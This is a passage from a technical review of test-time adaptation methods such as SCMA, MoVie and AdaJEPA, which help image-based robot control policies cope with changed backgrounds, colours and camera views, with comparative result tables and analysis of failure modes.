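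SCMA's main results carry a serious qualification because they use rewards from the new scene. A third loss compares these rewards with the ones the world model predicts from the denoised images. Zhou and colleagues also report results without this loss. The table gives average returns over five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, alongside those of PAD and of MoVie, a method for adapting to changed camera views.

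| Change | PAD | MoVie | SCMA without reward | SCMA with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video background | 159 | 58 | 317 | 841 |
| Moving camera | 703 | 713 | 451 | 861 |
| Random colours | 652 | 196 | 646 | 906 |
| A quarter of the image covered | 140 | 66 | 312 | 895 |

As Zhou and colleagues report, SCMA has the highest average of the adaptation methods even without reward, but it leads PAD by only 432 to 413 across the four kinds of change. SCMA does much better than PAD with videos and covered images, much worse with a moving camera, and about the same with random colours.

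Differences in the set-up make the comparison even less certain. SCMA adapted for 100,000 steps in each new scene, or 400,000 with videos. PAD's scores with random colours are identical to those Hansen and colleagues published in 2020, when each PAD agent had a single episode to adapt. SCMA also started from Dreamer, an agent that plans with a world model during training. The published tables don't give Dreamer's return before adaptation, so they don't separate the effect of the updates from the quality of the starting policy.

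Policies that never adapt are a stronger baseline. SVEA averaged 468 with videos and 895 with random colours. SGQN, which trains a policy to focus on the pixels that matter for its task, averaged 748 with videos. Without reward, SCMA scored well below these frozen policies, with 317 on videos and 646 on random colours. With reward, it beat them, but it was then using information that was not available to them.

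Rewards help SCMA most when the outcome depends on a small object. On ball-in-cup with video backgrounds, SCMA scored 809 with rewards and 215 without them. The ball covers so few pixels that the denoising model can erase it with little increase in reconstruction error, but erasing it removes the information needed to predict when the ball lands in the cup. On finger-spin, where the moving parts are larger, removing rewards lowered the score only from 948 to 769.

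Because a denoising model works on images, it can serve several policies. An adapted encoder is useful only to its own head, since each head uses features differently. Zhou and colleagues trained a denoising model with a Dreamer agent on partly covered images, then placed the model in front of an SGQN policy, whose average return rose from 276 to 519. They also used a denoising model adapted to walker-stand for walker-walk, where the agent scored 652, compared with 722 for a model trained on walker-walk.

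Adaptation took between ten minutes and 6.6 hours on one graphics card to reach 90% of the final return with videos. The only evidence from real robots comes from recordings, and the robot did not act on the denoised images. The researchers filmed a robot picking up an apple under changed conditions and measured how well an inverse dynamics model could predict its movements from the images. Denoising reduced the error from 3.75 to 3.52 with fruit in the background and from 3.83 to 3.73 under blue light, compared with an error of 2.86 in the ordinary scene.

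### When equal distributions pair the wrong states

Both methods compare collections of images or features without knowing which old and new images show the same state. The collections can therefore match perfectly even if the method systematically confuses one state with another.

Zhou and colleagues make this ambiguity precise by calling two visual changes homogeneous if they produce the same distribution of cluttered images for every sequence of actions. It is impossible to distinguish such changes using unpaired data, however much is available. They prove that a denoising model minimizes the matching objective if and only if it reverses one of the homogeneous changes, only one of which is the change that actually occurred.

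For a simplified case with single images and no actions, they also count the possibilities. A visual change carries the probability of each clean image over to its cluttered version, so the only images that can be confused are those with equal probabilities. If the clean images fall into groups of $K_1, K_2, \dots$ equally probable ones, the number of homogeneous changes is

$$\prod_j K_j! .$$

Three equally likely images can be paired with their cluttered versions in six ways. If all the probabilities differ, only the right pairing remains.

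This could go wrong in the reaching task. Suppose the disc is on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half, and never affects how the arm moves. A denoising model that always showed the disc on the opposite side would produce exactly the right distribution of image sequences, but the gripper would go to the wrong side every time. Rewards would reveal the mistake at once, because the arm would receive no reward when the denoised image showed it touching the disc.

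Dynamics can rule out some wrong pairings. Suppose the agent on a line starts from positions spread evenly around zero and moves at random. When the light halves the image values, an encoder weight of $-2$ gives the same distribution of features as the correct weight of $+2$. But with the negative weight, a command to move right lowers the feature, so the forward and inverse models would both make errors. Those errors would not reveal the swapped disc, because no command moves it.

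It also helps that adaptation starts from the trained weights and changes them gradually. In the example, gradient descent begins at $+1$ and reaches $+2$ without passing through zero. ILA's success on the UR-5 arm indicates that the encoder found the right pairing there, even though the disc's position had no effect on the random movements. Engineers can also restrict what the model can change. For simulated robot-arm tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a denoising model that can only scale down the pixel values and add a correction for lighting, so it is less able to redraw the scene than their general model.

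Matching the feature distributions can also make the features worse if the agent visits different states in the two scenes. Suppose a cube starts on the left in half of the stored episodes but in 80% of the new ones. To make the distributions equal, the encoder has to give 30% of all new episodes the features of a cube on the right, although the cube is on the left.

Changed physics has a similar effect. If friction halves the agent's movements on the line, its random actions carry it less far, so its features spread out less than the stored ones. Matching the spread would increase the encoder's weight from 1 towards 2, and the agent would stop short of its target. Yoneda and colleagues state that they assume the agent visits similar states, and moves between them in similar ways, in both scenes. They also say that the data should include important, high-reward states, which random actions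 may rarely reach. They were surprised that random data worked so well.

Experiments with robot demonstrations suggest this concern is justified. In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained policies on many demonstrations from one simulated scene and a few from another that looked different. In one version they also minimized the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of features. In the parts of the new scene that the demonstrations covered, success averaged 50% with this matching and 71% without it. On one task with a new viewpoint, matching reduced success from 76% to 18%. Outside those parts, the averages were about equal, at 30% and 28%.

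Cheng and colleagues argue that matching the overall distributions disrupts the structure that the policy needs to choose its actions. Their alternative compares each image's features together with the robot's own pose, which is known in both scenes. It can also leave some examples unmatched, so that states found in only one scene are not matched incorrectly. This raised success to 78% and 36%. The training took place before deployment and used demonstrations, so these figures do not apply to ILA, but the same method might help there, since a robot usually knows its own pose during adaptation.

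*BEACON* (2026) provides another sign that the closeness of a feature match is a poor measure of its usefulness. In tests on stacking blocks and tidying away a mug, the policy that minimized MMD had the most closely matched features of the methods compared, but not the highest success rate.

Matching only the range of features that occur, and not how often they occur, would relax the requirement. Yoneda and colleagues point to work on this kind of alignment as a possible way to improve ILA. Such alignment would remove the pressure to relabel cubes in the example above, but not the ambiguity of the swapped disc. Paired data can remove both, but it requires knowing the new scene in advance. *BIFROST* (2026) trains an encoder on paired data from the original and target settings, freezes it, and then trains the policy on its features. The encoder and policy run in the target setting without updates.

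## Camera changes: adapting the encoder against a frozen dynamics model

In tests by Yoneda and colleagues, PAD and ILA recovered least when the camera moved. *MoVie* (Yang, Ze and Xu, 2023) presents a method designed for this case. The method freezes the dynamics model and updates the encoder until its features follow the same dynamics as in training.

### Why a moved camera differs from a recoloured scene

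Moving the camera changes where objects appear in the image, whereas new colours or lighting change pixel values but not object positions. How far each object shifts depends on its distance from the camera. If the camera slides left, a nearby gripper moves further across the image than the table behind it. The new view may also foreshorten a limb, hide an object or leave the agent out of the frame.

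These displacements matter because the encoder's features depend on where an object appears in the image. In the agents Yang and colleagues used for most tasks, the convolutional layers reduce the image to a three-by-three grid, and a final layer applies separate weights to each cell. A gripper that appears in another cell therefore produces different features, even if its shape and colour are the same.

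Training on altered colours and backgrounds does not solve the problem of camera changes. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) rotated the camera for nine kinds of agent, several built to tolerate visual change. All nine performed much worse, and none could control its body reliably.

### How MoVie adapts the encoder

MoVie needs an agent that already has a forward dynamics model. Yang and colleagues used TD-MPC, which learns one during ordinary training and plans with it. At each step, TD-MPC predicts the results of many possible action sequences and carries out the first action of the best one. MoVie therefore doesn't change the training procedure, whereas PAD adds an auxiliary task to it.

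After deployment, MoVie freezes the forward model, written here as $C^*_{\text{fwd}}$, and trains the encoder $F$ on the loss

$$L_{\text{view}} = \lVert C^*_{\text{fwd}}(F(o_t), a_t) - F(o_{t+1}) \rVert_2 .$$

Suppose a wider field of view shrinks everything in the image by a sixth. A command that used to move the gripper by 12 pixels now moves it by 10. The frozen model still predicts the feature change for a 12-pixel movement, so the loss rises, and the encoder can lower it by magnifying the image.

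An ordinary convolutional encoder has no simple way to magnify an image, so Yang and colleagues insert two spatial transformers, small modules that learn to warp their input. In each module, a small network outputs six numbers $\phi$. To fill position $(x, y)$ of the warped image, the module takes the value at position $(x^s, y^s)$ of the original:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x^s \\ y^s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \phi_{11} & \phi_{12} & \phi_{13} \\ \phi_{21} & \phi_{22} & \phi_{23} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

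This affine warp can shift, rotate, stretch or slant the image. One module warps each raw frame separately, so it can correct frames differently as the camera moves. The other warps the output of the first convolutional layer.

The deployment loop has three steps:

1. The agent carries out an action and stores the transition in a buffer that holds 256 of them.
2. It makes 32 updates to the warp modules and the encoder, each on a random batch of 32 stored transitions.
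3. It encodes the new image with the updated weights and plans its next action.

The learning rate is $10^{-5}$ for the warp modules. For the encoder it is $10^{-7}$, or $10^{-6}$ on the robot-arm tasks. TD-MPC's training rate is $10^{-3}$, so most of the encoder's weights change very slowly by comparison. But an episode of 250 decisions involves 8,000 updates. Unlike PAD's batches, these batches mix different actions.

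A change in the field of view only rescales the image around its centre, so an affine warp can reverse it exactly, apart from lost resolution. A warp can only approximate the effect of moving the camera, because the same warp applies to the whole image and cannot shift near objects further than distant ones. MoVie may also mistake slower movement for a wider view, just as the agent on a line could not tell dim light from friction. Yang and colleagues changed only the camera, so their tests did not cover this confusion.

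The idea of carrying a dynamics model over to new observations is slightly older. In *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used one to help a reinforcement-learning agent learn its policy faster on a target task.

### Results on 18 tasks

The experiments cover 11 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, four tasks with a simulated xArm robot arm, and three tasks with Adroit, a simulated dexterous hand. For Adroit, the agents used MoDem, a version of TD-MPC that also learns from a few demonstrations. Every agent trained with one fixed camera and was then tested under four camera changes: a new fixed position, movement along a path, random shaking, and a wider field of view. Each result is an average over three seeds, with 20 consecutive episodes per seed, and the agent kept adapting throughout.

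The next table averages results over the four camera changes. Two variants show how much each part of the method contributes. One keeps the frozen forward model but omits the warp modules, and the other keeps the warp modules but uses inverse dynamics instead of the forward model.

| Domain | Training view | No adaptation | Frozen forward model, no warp | Inverse dynamics with warp | MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
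| DeepMind Control, return | 852 | 493 | 521 | 427 | 656 |
| xArm, success rate | 87% | 28% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Adroit, success rate | 74% | 21% | 30% | 21% | 53% |

Relative to no adaptation, MoVie's gains are 33% in DeepMind Control, 86% on xArm and 152% on Adroit. The last figure depends heavily on one task. Opening a door almost never succeeded without adaptation and succeeded 74% of the time with it. On the other two Adroit tasks, the average rose from 31% to about 42%, a relative gain of a third. (For the door, the published scores of all four methods are identical with the new position and the travelling camera, so one set may be a copying error.)

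In DeepMind Control, the frozen forward model raised the return by only 28 points without the warp modules. Adding the modules raised it by another 136. The frozen model therefore helps little there unless the encoder can also make the right kind of correction.

The gains also vary with the kind of camera change:

| Camera change | DeepMind Control, before and after | xArm, before and after | Adroit, before and after |
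|---|---|---|---|
| New fixed position | 396, 623 | 16%, 46% | 8%, 34% |
| Travelling camera | 606, 674 | 20%, 42% | 15%, 45% |
| Shaking camera | 442, 558 | 42%, 45% | 30%, 63% |
| Wider field of view | 527, 771 | 34%, 75% | 31%, 68% |

MoVie recovered 75% to 85% of the lost performance in each domain when the field of view was widened, but 39% to 50% when the camera position changed. One would expect this difference from an affine warp, although the two changes may also differ in severity. MoVie recovered a smaller share of the loss when the camera moved farther. On cheetah, where the training view gives a return of 658, adaptation raised the return from 266 to 467 for a small change of position and from 49 to 215 for a large one.

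Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the shaking camera is a weak case for MoVie, but point out that real cameras usually move more smoothly. On xArm it was the mildest of the four changes before adaptation, with 42% success, yet MoVie added only three points. On finger-spin the average return was 284 with a spread of 474, consistent with one run of about 830 and two near zero. This may be partly because these agents infer speed from a short stack of frames. When the camera jumps between frames, a motionless object seems to move, so the warp has to correct each frame accurately for the agent to infer the right speeds.

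Adaptation lowered the score in eight of the 72 combinations of task and camera change. The largest falls were on walker-stand, from 804 to 712 with a travelling camera and from 835 to 688 with a shaking one. Both alternative methods also lowered those two scores. A body that stands still produces almost no motion for the frozen model to predict, so the updates may fit the camera's motion instead. Pushing with the xArm also got worse under shaking, from 64% to 57%. With a wider field of view, MoVie improved results on all 18 tasks.

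### The comparison with inverse dynamics

In DeepMind Control, the inverse-dynamics variant's return fell by 13% on average. It fell by 26% with a shaking camera and rose by 3% with a wider field of view. The warp modules did not cause the loss, because this variant did even worse on the five tasks where Yang and colleagues removed them.

This does not establish that forward dynamics is the better signal for camera changes. The two methods differ in more than the prediction task, because the inverse model kept training with the encoder during deployment while MoVie's forward model stayed frozen. TD-MPC's standard training also does not include an inverse-dynamics task, so the inverse-dynamics variant may have lacked the joint training that PAD relies on.

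Yang and colleagues compared MoVie with PAD itself on two tasks. Averaged over the four camera changes, MoVie scored 960 on ball-in-cup and 747 on finger-spin, while PAD scored 838 and 216. PAD's finger-spin agent was already weaker in the training view, scoring 710 to MoVie's 985, but that explains only part of the gap. PIE-G, an agent with a pretrained encoder and no adaptation, averaged 704 on finger-spin, much closer to MoVie.

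### What happens when the dynamics model can change

Yang and colleagues also let the forward model train together with the encoder. The table gives averages over the four camera changes.

| Task | No adaptation | Forward model fine-tuned | Forward model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 876 | 553 | 960 |
| Finger, spin | 385 | 211 | 747 |
| Cheetah, run | 209 | 411 | 434 |
| xArm, push | 57% | 53% | 64% |
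| xArm, hammer | 12% | 6% | 32% |

On four of the five tasks, the agent performed worse with a fine-tuned forward model than with no adaptation. The frozen and fine-tuned versions used the same images, warp modules and form of loss, so the harm came from letting the forward model change. A frozen model holds the encoder to the features of the training view, which the rest of the agent still relies on. If both are updated, the loss can fall even as the encoder shifts to new features that the rest of the agent cannot use.

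It is unclear from the scores how this happened. The features may have collapsed towards a constant, or the two networks may have divided the correction between them, as the two weights of the imaginary agent did in dim light. Measuring how much the features still varied after adaptation would help distinguish these explanations.

Fine-tuning the forward model may also hurt agents that plan by changing how they choose actions. TD-MPC plans with the same forward model that MoVie uses in its loss, so fine-tuning that model affects both the agent's planning and the training signal for the encoder. One way to separate these effects would be to plan with the original model and fine-tune a copy for the loss. If scores still fell, the damage would have to come through the encoder. In PAD, the auxiliary head is not used to choose actions and its target is a recorded action, so it is less surprising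 that freezing the head made little difference.

Cheetah is an exception, and none of these explanations accounts for it. Fine-tuning nearly doubled its return, and with a wider field of view, fine-tuning scored 562, compared with 533 for the frozen model.

Freezing the dynamics model is not enough to make a dynamics loss safe. Yoneda and colleagues' frozen dynamics models hurt performance when used alone, including after a camera change. Several differences might explain why MoVie did better. Its forward model was trained together with the agent's encoder, its warp modules favour geometric corrections, its encoder changes slowly, and it was tested on different camera changes. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the two methods.

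### Cost, and later work on moved cameras

Test-time training took about an hour per seed on one RTX 3090 graphics card and used less than two gigabytes of its memory. In DeepMind Control, that is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision, which is too slow for many robots unless the updates run in parallel with control or happen less often. Adaptation usually converged within a few episodes, so a robot might be able to stop adapting early. The 2023 study did not test the method on a real robot, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

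Later comparisons have been less favourable to MoVie. In 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues, it barely beat PAD with a moving camera and fell far behind PAD when the colours changed, which a geometric warp cannot undo.

In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, Yuan, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested MoVie on eight simulated manipulation tasks with a different viewpoint in each episode. MoVie succeeded in 1% to 11% of episodes, depending on the task. Their own policy, trained with a second camera at random positions, succeeded in 76% to 98% without any updates. Changing the viewpoint every episode favors a policy trained on many views over one that has to adapt to each new view. The figures are also somewhat doubtful, because MoVie's scores on the first four tasks, including the spreads, are identical to PIE-G's.

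The vision-language-action models of 2026, which are large policies that follow written instructions, still succeed much less often when the camera is moved. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that as the camera shift grew from small to large, the success rate fell from 85.2% to 46.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 92.4% to 45.0% for π0.5.

Several recent methods correct the image and leave the policy's weights unchanged. *GS-VLA* (2026) avoids fine-tuning the policy for a new view because doing so might ruin the policy's existing skills. A small module in front of the policy uses depth and the camera's parameters to reconstruct the view from the original camera position.

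*Homeward* (2026) tested this kind of correction using exact depth and camera positions from the simulator. Reprojecting the images into the training view raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under the most severe shifts from 35.5% to 82.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from the images and could be recovered without changing the policy. A real robot has to estimate the geometry, so 82.9% is closer to an upper bound than to an expected result. The correction also used depth, which is not available to MoVie's affine warp.

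Correcting the images also takes computation. *VistaBot* (2026), which generates the missing view and has run on a real robot, produces about three commands per second.

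## Adapting a world model while the robot plans

MoVie adapts the encoder but keeps the forward dynamics model frozen. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates both. Its agent plans movements with a world model instead of using a policy head, and corrects the model from the results before planning again.

The name refers to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the features of the next image instead of its pixels. The encoder and forward model train together on recorded movements, without rewards.

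### Planning towards a goal image

The agent receives its task as a goal image. In PushT, the test bed for visual changes, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to the position in that image. The agent plans as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into features $z_t$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner proposes sequences of actions, and the forward model predicts the features that each would produce, one step after another.
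3. The planner scores each sequence by how far its predicted features $\hat z$ are from the goal's, with weights $\alpha_k$ for the steps of the plan:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \alpha_k \lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

4. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Here each plan covers 25 time steps, and the agent executes five of them before replanning. Wang and colleagues used two planners. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples 200 action sequences, keeps the best ones, and samples again near those, for ten rounds. The other planner improves a single action sequence by gradient descent through the forward model.

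A visual shift can mislead the planner about both where the block is and where it will go, because the forward model starts from unfamiliar features. Each prediction feeds the next, so small errors grow over the length of a plan.

### One gradient step between plans

After each group of actions, the agent can compare the features it predicted with those of the image it now sees. It keeps the five latest transitions in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ and takes one gradient step on

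$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert C_{\text{fwd}}(F(o_i), a_i) - \operatorname{sg}(F(o_{i+1})) \rVert^2 .$$

The step changes only the last block of the forward model and the small network at the end of the encoder that maps the output of the convolutional layers to the final features. The next plan uses the new weights. Every episode starts from the original weights and an empty buffer.

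The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, which treats the observed features as a fixed target when computing the gradient. Without it, the encoder could lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction, which can lead directly to constant-feature collapse. Collapse is still possible with the stop-gradient, because the agent recomputes the targets with the updated encoder at the next step.

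The small size of the update seems to be enough to keep the encoder from producing constant features. Wang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient while still taking one step on the last layers, and planning success was similar. The earlier layers keep extracting the same shapes and edges, so only the final mapping can lose information. It would have to change a great deal to produce constant features, and the updates are small. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) reran the method with the same learning rates and restarted the optimizer, Adam, at every update, so that every step was a first step. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.00001 for the encoder, so no encoder weight can move by more than about 0.0003 over 30 updates.

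MoVie makes thousands of updates per episode, while AdaJEPA makes 20 or 30. This may be why AdaJEPA can update its forward model without the damage that Yang and colleagues saw, but nobody has run the two methods with the same number of updates.

### Success under visual change

Wang and colleagues trained a world model on 16,000 PushT recordings with a grey block, a blue pusher and a green T fixed on the table as a reference mark. They then blurred the images, darkened them, added salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), or painted one of the three objects red. Each result averages three test seeds of 50 episodes each. With 150 episodes, the standard error is about four percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. The seeds vary only the test episodes, not the training of the world model.

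Mete and colleagues report clear gains under blur, noise and dim light, and modest gains when the block or the reference mark turned red. They ran five seeds of 50 episodes and averaged the results for each corruption over four severities. The table gives their success rates for the gradient-descent planner with at most 20 plans per episode. Standard errors range from 0.8 to 3.4 points.

| PushT images | No adaptation | Forward model adapted | Forward model and encoder adapted |
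|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.2% | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Blur | 42.5% | 62.2% | 64.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 48.4% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Darkening | 42.1% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| Gamma (brightness curve) | 40.4% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Hue | 35.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% |
| Contrast | 48.6% | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| Shifted image | 40.2% | 46.4% | 50.4% |

Adapting both parts raised average success over the seven corruptions from 42.5% to 56.3%, but it also raised success on unaltered images from 59.2% to 74.0%. The gap between clean and corrupted images therefore grew slightly, from 16.7 to 17.7 points. With CEM as the planner, it grew from 20.6 to 22.5. So on PushT, AdaJEPA mostly improved a mediocre world model and did little to correct for the visual shift specifically. Blur and noise are partial exceptions, since their gains exceeded the gain on clean images. Success on darkened images rose by only about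 six points.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on training data fits this reading. For a model trained on only 1,000 recordings of a single block shape, adaptation raised success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%.

Better evidence of visual repair comes from a reaching task where Mete and colleagues used another world model, LeWorldModel. It succeeded in 98.4% of episodes with clean images, so there was almost no room for general improvement. The same seven kinds of corruption cut success to 52.8%, and adapting both parts raised it to 62.3%, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

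The method can also reduce success. In TwoRoom, a navigation task, adapting both parts lowered average success on corrupted images from 61.0% to 57.1%, and under blur from 68.7% to 59.4%. Wang and colleagues had concluded from their own tests that adaptation is safe in a familiar scene. The TwoRoom results do not clearly contradict that, because success on clean images fell by only 1.2 points, but engineers would want to use adaptation when images are corrupted. Mete and colleagues do not establish why success fell.

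### When colour identifies the block

Painting the pusher red did little lasting harm to the planner's success rate, which rose from 53.6% to 77.6% in the re-run with CEM after both parts adapted. Average success across all three recolourings rose only from 38.1% to 44.5%, so the average for the other two, a red block and a red reference mark, fell from about 30% to 28%. With a red block, the planner succeeded in only 16% of episodes before adaptation.

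Wang and colleagues think the model relies on colour to tell the movable block from the fixed mark. Both are T-shaped, and in the training recordings the grey T moves when the pusher touches it while the green T never moves. A red T matches neither colour. If the encoder mistakes the fixed mark for the block, it will register no movement when the block is pushed. Adaptation can then reduce the forward model's error by making it predict that pushing has no effect, which would make the plans worse.

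The encoder's last stage also cannot recover a distinction that the earlier layers failed to make. Wang and colleagues suggest handling this case during training, by varying the colours or penalizing features that depend on them.

### Which layers, and how many steps

For visual changes, Wang and colleagues found that updating both the encoder and the forward model worked better than updating the forward model alone. They explain that the mismatch enters through the encoder, so the forward model cannot fully correct it. In the re-run, updating the encoder also helped, but only slightly, adding 1.6 points on average with the gradient-descent planner and about 2.5 with CEM. For blocks of unfamiliar shape, it added almost nothing.

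The choice of layer within the forward model can matter more. In mazes with new layouts, the gradient-descent planner succeeded in 53.3% of episodes without adaptation, 66.0% when the last block of the forward model adapted and 78.7% when the first block did (the encoder's last stage adapted in both cases). Mete and colleagues found a similar difference on darkened PushT images, where adapting the first block instead of the last raised AdaJEPA's success from 44.7% to 68.7%. Wang and colleagues describe performance as not highly sensitive to the layers chosen. That description is hard to reconcile with a 24-point difference, and an engineer would have to find the better layer before deployment.

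The tests of step count used two block shapes, a familiar T and an unfamiliar square, instead of visual corruptions. Every combination of step count and learning rate beat the frozen model. Five times the training rate worked well for a single step but could overshoot with several, while a fifth of the training rate needed more steps to do as well. One or two steps at the training rate or double that rate worked on both shapes. Buffer design mattered less, with success ranging from 81% to 87% on the T and from 35% to 44% on the square across designs, including one with no buffer.

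On an H200 graphics card, one step added about 0.03 seconds to the 0.24 seconds that CEM needed for a plan. MoVie's updates take far longer.

### Learning only from the actions taken

An adapting planner collects its own training data, so it can fail to correct errors in its model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing the block from the left will not move it. The planner then never pushes from the left, so it never observes the transition that would correct the mistake, even though its prediction error on the actions it does try can become very small.

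To counter this, Mete and colleagues add the planner's own cost to the loss:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{plan}} .$$

$L_{\text{plan}}$ averages the predicted distance to the goal over the action sequences the planner has just considered. Lowering it changes the forward model so that it predicts those sequences will bring the agent closer to the goal. The agent is then more likely to try one, and if it fails, the prediction loss corrects the model. The gradient of $L_{\text{plan}}$ never reaches the encoder, which could otherwise shrink the distance by giving every image the features of the goal.

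With both parts adapting, this optimistic version raised success on corrupted PushT images from 47.8% to 74.7%, compared with 60.7% for AdaJEPA. Each plan took about 20 milliseconds longer. Reversing the sign of the added term, which made the model pessimistic, lowered success below AdaJEPA's in both tests. The optimistic agents did not consistently predict their own transitions better, so a falling prediction loss is a poor measure of whether planning has improved. Success with the red block remained near 16%, and optimism did not prevent the harm in TwoRoom.

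### Feature drift with a planner and with a policy head

AdaJEPA's encoder feeds a planner that compares two sets of the encoder's features, whereas the encoders in PAD and ILA feed a frozen policy head. In Mete and colleagues' loop, the agent re-encodes the goal image before every plan, so an update that shifts all the features equally doesn't change the distance to the goal.

The imaginary agent on a line shows how much this could help. Give it a planner in place of its policy head, with features $z = w\,o$, a forward model that predicts $\hat z' = z + v a$, and a goal image taken at $x = 1$ in the current scene. When the light halves the image, the prediction is exact whenever $v = w/2$. The planner solves $z + v a = z_g$, which gives

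$$a = \frac{w}{2v}\,(1 - x) = 1 - x ,$$

and the agent reaches 1 however the two weights divide the correction between them. With the frozen policy head, a divided correction left it at 1.41. Friction leads to the same condition, $v = w/2$, and the planner correctly doubles its commands, whereas adapting the encoder for a frozen head made the agent stop at 0.5. A brightness offset appears in both images and cancels.

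This tolerance has limits. If the goal image came from the original, brighter scene, the agent would stop at 2 for every value of $w$, because the two images would no longer be comparable. Setting both weights to zero also makes the prediction exact, but then every plan has the same score. In a real network, the planner measures plain distance between features, so an update that shrinks the features for the block's angle would reduce the angle's effect on a plan's score.

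Neither group tests whether feature drift harms a planner less than it harms a frozen policy head, so this claim is an inference from the design. A direct test would encode the goal once, keep those features fixed while the encoder adapts, and compare the result with the usual loop. AdaJEPA's success is weak evidence for the claim because its encoder hardly drifts. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the original features back into images, and it still produced recognizable scenes from the adapted model's predictions.

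### Other world models that adapt without reward

A planner can also depend on the features keeping the meaning they had during training. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) plans without a goal image. It rates each predicted outcome with a reward head, which was trained before deployment to estimate the task score from the features. It updates only the forward model and freezes the encoder, so that the reward head remains valid and the prediction targets do not move. Across eight changes in physics that left the images looking the same as in training, the best average score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1.

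*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) likewise keeps the encoder frozen and addresses physical changes. It trains small added modules on the prediction error after each of the first three episodes. *AdaWorldPolicy* (2026) instead updates all of its modules, including the one that generates actions, based on errors in predicted force and the gap between its world model's predictions and what the robot then observes. Zhou and colleagues keep the world model fixed and use it to train a denoising model.

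The methods with frozen encoders might still help under a visual shift, since adapting only the forward model produced most of AdaJEPA's gain on corrupted PushT images. But Zhang and colleagues' reward head would be the obstacle, because it would still take the shifted features of each new image as input. A better forward model would only predict those features more accurately.

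## Long deployments and successive changes

PAD and AdaJEPA return to their trained weights at the start of every episode, so a bad update can harm at most one episode. A robot that works in the same building for weeks might do better by keeping its updates, but it would also keep the harmful ones. Few studies of image-based policies have tested this, and the most relevant results conflict.

### PAD over longer episodes

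In 2020, Hansen and colleagues ran PAD on episodes ten times the usual length. The colours differed from those in training but stayed fixed during each episode. With one update per decision, a long episode has 1,250 to 5,000 updates, depending on the task. The group left out ball-in-cup and finger-turn because they are goal-oriented tasks. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over ten seeds, with the relative gain from adaptation at both episode lengths.

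| Task | Long episode, no updates | Long episode, PAD | Gain, long episode | Gain, usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 3,830 ± 547 | 5,505 ± 592 | 44% | 15% |
| Walker, stand | 7,832 ± 209 | 8,566 ± 121 | 9% | 7% |
| Cartpole, swing up | 6,528 ± 539 | 7,093 ± 592 | 9% | 8% |
| Cartpole, balance | 7,746 ± 526 | 7,670 ± 293 | −1% | 2% |
| Finger, spin | 7,249 ± 642 | 7,496 ± 655 | 3% | 6% |
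| Cheetah, run | 1,117 ± 530 | 1,208 ± 487 | 8% | 31% |
| Reacher, easy | 1,788 ± 441 | 2,152 ± 506 | 20% | 6% |

PAD raised the average return on six of the seven tasks, and the drop on the seventh, cartpole-balance, was far smaller than the spread between seeds. Thousands of updates therefore did not ruin these policies, but they helped much more than a few hundred updates only on walker-walk. The other six tasks together gained about 6% at both deployment lengths.

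These results fit the conjecture of Hansen and colleagues that drift does little harm because the updates keep optimizing an objective from joint training. But their maze agents had also trained jointly on inverse dynamics, and the updates ruined their performance even when the maze hadn't changed.

Each long episode also contained only one visual shift. The video backgrounds changed constantly, but those episodes were the usual length. Neither experiment shows what happens when a policy adapts to one scene, keeps the new weights and then has to adapt to another.

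### A contrary result from Duke

Oswald (2025), in the Duke University master's thesis *Extending Test-Time Domain Adaptation to Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, was much more pessimistic. Oswald used self-supervised auxiliary tasks to adapt soft actor-critic agents in continuous-control environments, and found a significant risk that the agents would overfit to the auxiliary tasks, which severely degraded their control. The risk was greatest when an agent had to adapt to several new domains in sequence. The abstract does not give the control tasks, auxiliary losses, learning rates or returns, so readers cannot tell from it how much control degraded or which part of the set-up was responsible.

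Both studies used soft actor-critic, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm is not the explanation. PAD's episodes were long, so the number of updates alone is also an unlikely explanation. Three other differences seem more plausible.

One possible explanation is the auxiliary task. Hansen and colleagues ran their long episodes only with inverse dynamics, their most reliable choice. With rotation prediction or CURL, updates lowered the return on about half of the control tasks. If Oswald used a less reliable auxiliary task like these, the two results may not conflict.

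The agents may also have had too little varied data for the size of their updates, which can hurt a policy even when the training signal is right. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned their agents with real rewards from a single episode in the new colours, and on all three tasks they tried, the return fell below that of an agent with no updates. On walker-stand it fell from 743 to 661. With 100 episodes of rewards it reached 784, slightly below PAD's 797.

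The last difference, which Oswald singles out, is the sequence of domains. PAD's published tests never carry weights from one changed scene into the next.

### How a sequence of changes can weaken a policy

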